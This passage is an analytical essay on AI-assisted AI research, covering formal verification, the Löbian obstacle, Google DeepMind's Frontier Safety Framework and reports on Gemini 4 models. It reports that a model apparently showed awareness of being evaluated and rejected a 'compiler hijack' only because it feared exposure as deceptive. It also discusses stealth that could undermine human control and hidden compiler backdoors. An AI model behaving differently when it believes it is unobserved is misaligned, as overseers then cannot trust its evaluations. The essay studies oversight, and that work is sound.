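Google's newer models fit less well with Drexler's picture of AI improving AI without one self-directed agent. Google has seen Gemini 4 Carbon, announced in autumn 2026, run for days on difficult engineering tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reports that the later Gemini 4 Neon can direct several copies of a smaller model in parallel. Drexler makes a good case that AI can improve without such agents, but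 companies can still choose to build them, and they have a commercial reason to, since splitting a long job into small, separately checked tasks takes people's time.

His approach works best for sorting routines and kernels, because people can inspect them before use. It can also make a whole model safer if the developer limits the model to tasks with checkable results, but a general assistant has no such limit.

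*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes a three-part approach to getting stronger evidence of safety. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check that proof.

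| System | What the world model describes | What the specification requires | State of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine | The effect of each processor instruction | The same items in ascending order | Complete for five items after 541 tests |
| Attention kernel | How the chip stores and rounds numbers | An error below a set limit for every permitted input | Tools prove exact formulas but ignore rounding |
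| General language model | How people and computers respond to its output | No unacceptable harm | None |

With this approach, for example, a language model could propose settings for a power grid while a much simpler program rejects any setting outside proven limits. The proof then has to cover only the simpler program and the grid, not every parameter of the language model. Borg's feasibility check limits the scheduling rule in the same way.

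Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. He doubts that anyone can model complicated systems such as human biology well enough to get strong guarantees about the most serious AI risks.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for uncertainty. The world model can include a range of possibilities, and the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm. But that limit is calculated from the world model, so it doesn't account for any way of causing harm that the model leaves out.

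The disagreement is therefore about whether people can write world models that are cautious enough to include the real dangers and precise enough to permit useful actions. Dickson's objection matters little for a sorting routine, because processor instructions have exact definitions. It matters more for a kernel, where the world model must describe rounding, and most for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

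### Trusting a successor that reasons

A different line of research studies AI systems that design their own successors. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only if it can prove that the action serves its goal. To build a successor that follows the same rule, the agent needs a general reason to trust whatever the successor proves, because it cannot examine all the successor's future actions in advance.

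If both use the same proof system, T, the agent needs to show within T that anything T proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, prevents this:

```
if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true",
then T proves P
```

Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it could prove that if P has a proof in T, then P is true. By the theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1. A consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic therefore can't prove that all its own proofs are reliable. It can do this for some weaker systems, but then each successor has to reason with a weaker system than its designer used. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explore several ways around the problem, with only partial success.

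An engineer can check a sorting routine despite the theorem, because testing every ordering does not require assuming that every proof is true. A kernel checker also examines one kernel at a time. The engineer has to trust the checker, but the kernel itself does no reasoning.

The theorem does not apply directly to Gemini either, because Gemini doesn't choose its actions by formal proof and people decide whether to release its successor. It is still a reason for caution about whole models, because even an idealized agent that could prove facts about its successor would have no simple, general proof that a successor with the same standards is trustworthy.

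*Vingean Reflection* (2015), by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, addresses the broader problem of how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself. A spectator may be confident that a strong chess program will win without being able to predict all its moves, since anyone who could predict them all could play equally well. The agent likewise cannot predict everything its successor will do, so it needs reasons for trust that do not depend on knowing each action in advance.

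Engineers avoid this difficulty with sorting routines and kernels, which they can check against a reference. A whole model has no such reference, and it is hardest to judge on tasks it does better than the engineers. Fallenstein and Soares write about an AI that reasons about its successor, but people who evaluate a very capable model have much the same problem.

Testing a whole model is also difficult because the model, unlike a 17-instruction sorting routine, may recognize the test. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's safety documents for the model released before Carbon, the blogger thezvi says Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models. The evidence is mixed on how much this affects its test results.

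In reasoning quoted by the review, Argon rejects a "compiler hijack" because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI". The refusal is welcome, but the stated reason is about being exposed, so it doesn't show what Argon would do if it expected nobody to find out.

Ken Thompson's *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) showed that a compiler can put a hidden backdoor into programs, including new versions of itself, even when their source code looks clean. Any compiled component, including a sorting routine or kernel, could contain such a backdoor. Comparing outputs may not reveal it, because a program can return the right answer and also send data elsewhere. Engineers can reduce the risk by building with more than one compiler and by denying a component network access it doesn't need. Even if a kernel is safe, the model trained with it may not be.

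### When safeguards have to be ready

A component can also affect safety by making the next model arrive sooner. The 1% saving from the tile-size heuristic would shorten a 90-day training run by less than a day, which is unlikely to matter much by itself.

Many improvements together could matter because some safeguards take a fixed time to prepare. Suppose a team needs six months to build and test protections against a dangerous ability that it expects models to have in eight months. If faster research produces the ability in five months, the protections will be ready a month too late.

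Better checking can increase the pace of these changes. With a reliable automatic equivalence checker, Google could approve more kernels in less time and with fewer mistakes. Engineers have good reasons to want that, but slow expert review would no longer limit how quickly the changes accumulate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets out how the company plans to respond as its models become more capable. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protection. Two of them concern machine-learning research and development:

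| Critical level | What a model has to do to reach it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration level 1 | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Level 3, with stronger controls against one person acting alone and against data theft |
| Automation level 1 | It can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | Level 4, with further isolation of the model's parameters and stronger data-center security |

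The security levels follow a scale from the research organization RAND. They are meant to stop anyone from stealing the model or altering it without permission.

One verified kernel with a 1% effect is far below either critical level. But Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone", and AlphaEvolve is such a system. Someone who stole Gemini's parameters would not automatically have Google's evaluators, accelerator chips or engineers.

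The definition of the acceleration level has no numerical threshold. The level is also hard to detect in advance, because it depends on progress having already sped up. Google says it may use evidence about its own research speed as well as tests of the model. For most other dangers, outsiders might put more effort into exploiting the model than Google puts into testing it, but Google does not expect any outside group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does.

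Google sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to get an early warning. The gap should be large enough that a model can't cross a critical level before the next full assessment, but faster progress can make it too small. In an invented example, the critical score is 100, models gain 2 points a month and assessments are six months apart. An alert at 88 is then early enough. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, a model that scores 87 triggers no alert but passes 100 in just over three months.

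The Framework allows Google to test more often or lower the alert threshold if progress speeds up, but this works only if Google notices the speedup in time.

A model that reaches either research level also needs deployment protections, such as monitoring, limits on what it can do, and training that improves its behavior. Google must then make a structured case that the remaining risk is acceptable before it releases the model outside the company or puts it to high-risk use inside. Google can develop the model further without making this case, although the security recommendation still applies. Google can accept a lower security level if it judges that level adequate, for example because similar models elsewhere have the same protection.

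If a future Gemini reached the acceleration level and Google used it to rewrite training kernels, Google would have to apply the deployment protections only if it classified that work as high-risk internal use.

The April version also covers AI research capability in the same part of the Framework as misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) had listed research capability as a separate risk and described the approach to misalignment as exploratory. The April version adds a lower warning level for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their situation, that Google can't rule out that they could significantly undermine human control.

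frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but finds its new governance section thin. It also criticizes the continued reliance on Google's own judgment, with limited accountability to anyone outside. This criticism carries particular weight for the acceleration level, because most of the evidence about Google's research speed is inside Google.

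### What Google reported in autumn 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from end to end. It also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

A Russian-language news article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code and that people reviewed every change before release. Between April and September, the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% to 11.9%. Argon solved about half the tasks in an internal research test. People still had the main role in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

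These figures are consistent with little overall acceleration in research, because writing code is only one part of it. But Google's risk assessment relied on a survey of 12 senior leaders and specialists, who may all overlook the same things.

Google also tracked Gemini's improvement with an index built from 92 tests. Before April 1, 2026, the index rose by 0.091 points a month. Afterwards it rose by 0.118 points a month, about 30% faster. The difference was not statistically significant and could be chance, but a real acceleration of that size could also fail to reach significance after only a few months. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

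Google rated the risk from accelerated AI research as low for now. But according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that Argon, without protections, was approaching critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information, or the new warning level for stealth. Google said it had added mitigations in response.

In the review, thezvi also criticizes the growing use of "holistic assessments", in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgment. In thezvi's view, this works at a company with a strong safety culture but fails at one that only wants to look safe. According to thezvi, the major laboratories have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but none of them will make firm commitments.

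Some of Google's leaders described the same period very differently. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company was starting on a path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping to create the next Gemini. Vihan Jain, who leads work on recursive self-improvement at Google DeepMind, said this process speeds up when a training team asks for more use of Argon instead of more chips. These statements need not contradict the safety report, because a model can help build its successor without making the whole process much faster, as happened with the tile-size heuristic.

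Kavukcuoglu went further in his November interview with the Financial Times. He said self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, according to Mathur (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he also credited self-improvement with speeding up development. He said human oversight would remain essential and cited concern about losing control of more capable systems.

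This is harder to reconcile with the October finding. The process may have sped up after Google collected the data for the Argon report, or Kavukcuoglu, who gave no figure, may have described a smaller effect in broader terms. A substantial acceleration caused by AI assistance would meet the condition in Google's acceleration level, so the claim warrants a new assessment.

The release schedule leaves outsiders less time to study each model before the next arrives. Google announced Carbon two weeks after making Argon widely available, and Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Neon replaced Argon, whose safety report runs to 217 pages. The four releases do not prove that research has accelerated, since the models may have been in development at the same time.

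Google says Carbon uses the same layers of protection as Argon, and that Neon keeps Carbon's level of protection against severe misuse. Those statements describe safeguards during use and don't show whether either model speeds up AI research more than Argon did. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which links to each model's documentation, had an entry for Argon but none for Carbon when its newest entry was dated November 5.

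According to the Russian article, which cites an October report by Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected full recursive self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. The article does not give the number of specialists behind this forecast. Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, had already announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

Such a ban would have to define self-improvement. A broad definition could cover the tile-size heuristic, because a Gemini model wrote it and it speeds up the training of later Gemini models. A definition based on how much AI accelerates the whole research process would exclude it, but regulators would then need the measurements that Google now makes for itself.
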